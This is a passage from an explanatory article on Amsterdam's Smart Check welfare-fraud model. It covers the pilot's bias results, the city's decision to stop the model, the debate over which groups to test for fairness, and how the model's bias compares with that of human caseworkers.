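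The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly more likely than the old process to find applications that deserved investigation. The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, who had fewer problems than the people in the training data. A higher cutoff could have flagged fewer applications, but nobody has a simple explanation for why the bias changed direction.

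The city's own account is more favourable. According to its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more credible because they published their data and code, while the summary gives no figures. But the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

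"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 women and 800 men, suppose the model wrongly flagged 82 women and 67 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five even if the model treated women and men alike. If the error rates were higher, the same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias. A pilot of this size could raise a serious suspicion of bias but could hardly have ruled it out.

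### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 De Zwart recommended ending the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He said afterwards that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. On 17 April 2024 the elected city council agreed with his decision. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

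The city stopped much more because of the pilot results than because of the Participation Council's opposition. It had continued for twenty months after the council told it to stop. As late as 10 October 2023, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the city's auditors, the mayor and aldermen called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary, and said that a well-designed algorithm could reduce bias. They clearly had not accepted that the city shouldn't use such models. If the pilot had gone well, they would probably have continued.

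But the decision didn't follow from the results alone. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model, which an inconclusive analysis could have justified. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. In terms of inductive risk, he treated missing real discrimination as far worse than abandoning a useful tool. The childcare scandal made that understandable, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes growing political pressure. The Participation Council may have added to this pressure, but its documented effects were on the model's development. The team removed variables and, according to openresearch.amsterdam, took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. The platform says citizen participation played a crucial role in the development phase, which is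 fair with respect to those changes.

The auditors had advised the mayor and aldermen to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to require. The mayor and aldermen agreed and promised to start the discussion in the first half of 2024. By then, Groot Wassink had already applied his own standard.

The Participation Council didn't last much longer than the model. In December 2023 the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing it, and Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) withdrew the ordinance behind it. Nothing suggests that the abolition was a punishment. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) set up a successor made up of benefit recipients and their representatives that also has an advisory role.

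### Which groups to compare, and whether to screen at all

De Zwart had warned the city that correcting for nationality might hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, two categories of nationality, parents and non-parents, and three age bands make 24 groups. If the pilot's 1,600 applicants had been spread evenly, each group would have had about 67 people. If 10% were wrongly flagged, that would be six or seven people per group, and one or two more in one group could be due to chance.

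Somebody therefore has to choose a few groups to check. Amsterdam had a good reason to choose nationality, since most of the parents in the childcare scandal were migrants or the children of migrants. But Dutch welfare investigations had also harmed single mothers for decades, which would have been a good reason to check parents. A statistician can calculate the gap for any chosen group but can't decide which groups to check.

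Another problem is that all these measures compare applicants with each other. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) uses COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to illustrate what such comparisons leave out. In 2016, journalists showed that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just without that disparity. Someone who thinks it wrong to detain people for crimes they haven't yet committed would still object, because equal error rates don't address that concern.

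Even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged every group at the same rate and outperformed the caseworkers, the Participation Council's complaint about profiling would have been just as strong. The AI Act classifies AI that assesses eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so a city may use it with safeguards, but the council wanted this use stopped altogether. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wished the city had worked on rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients instead. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Bias tests are irrelevant to these arguments about what a welfare department is for.

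### Caseworkers are biased too

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was "a decision to go back to the analog process". That process is also biased, which the city knew only because it had tested its caseworkers while building the model. The engineers have a strong argument here, because they can test and correct a model in ways they can't with a caseworker. A model gives the same score to the same application every time, so testers can run it on thousands of old cases, find a bias, change the model and run it again. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and notes that the city made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias.

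If caseworkers wrongly flag women more often than men, a model that does the same is not obviously worse. That is a good answer to anyone who rejected Smart Check only because of its error rates. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this, but she didn't think it justified building a second system that might discriminate too. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, worried about two problems that a good bias score wouldn't help with: officials could hide behind the technology, and applicants would find its mistakes harder to correct.

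The engineers' argument also assumes that tests predict how a model will behave in use. Smart Check passed its main test, on nationality, and then showed the opposite bias in the pilot. But the pilot revealed this within months, while the caseworkers' bias had gone unmeasured for much longer.

A city can also test its caseworkers for bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that everyone has biases and announced a pilot of random checks alongside the usual suspicion-based ones. If random checks find errors equally often among women and men, but caseworkers send more women to investigators, the caseworkers are probably biased. Random checks would also have given Smart Check better training data than 3,400 cases the city had already chosen to investigate. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly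 postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.
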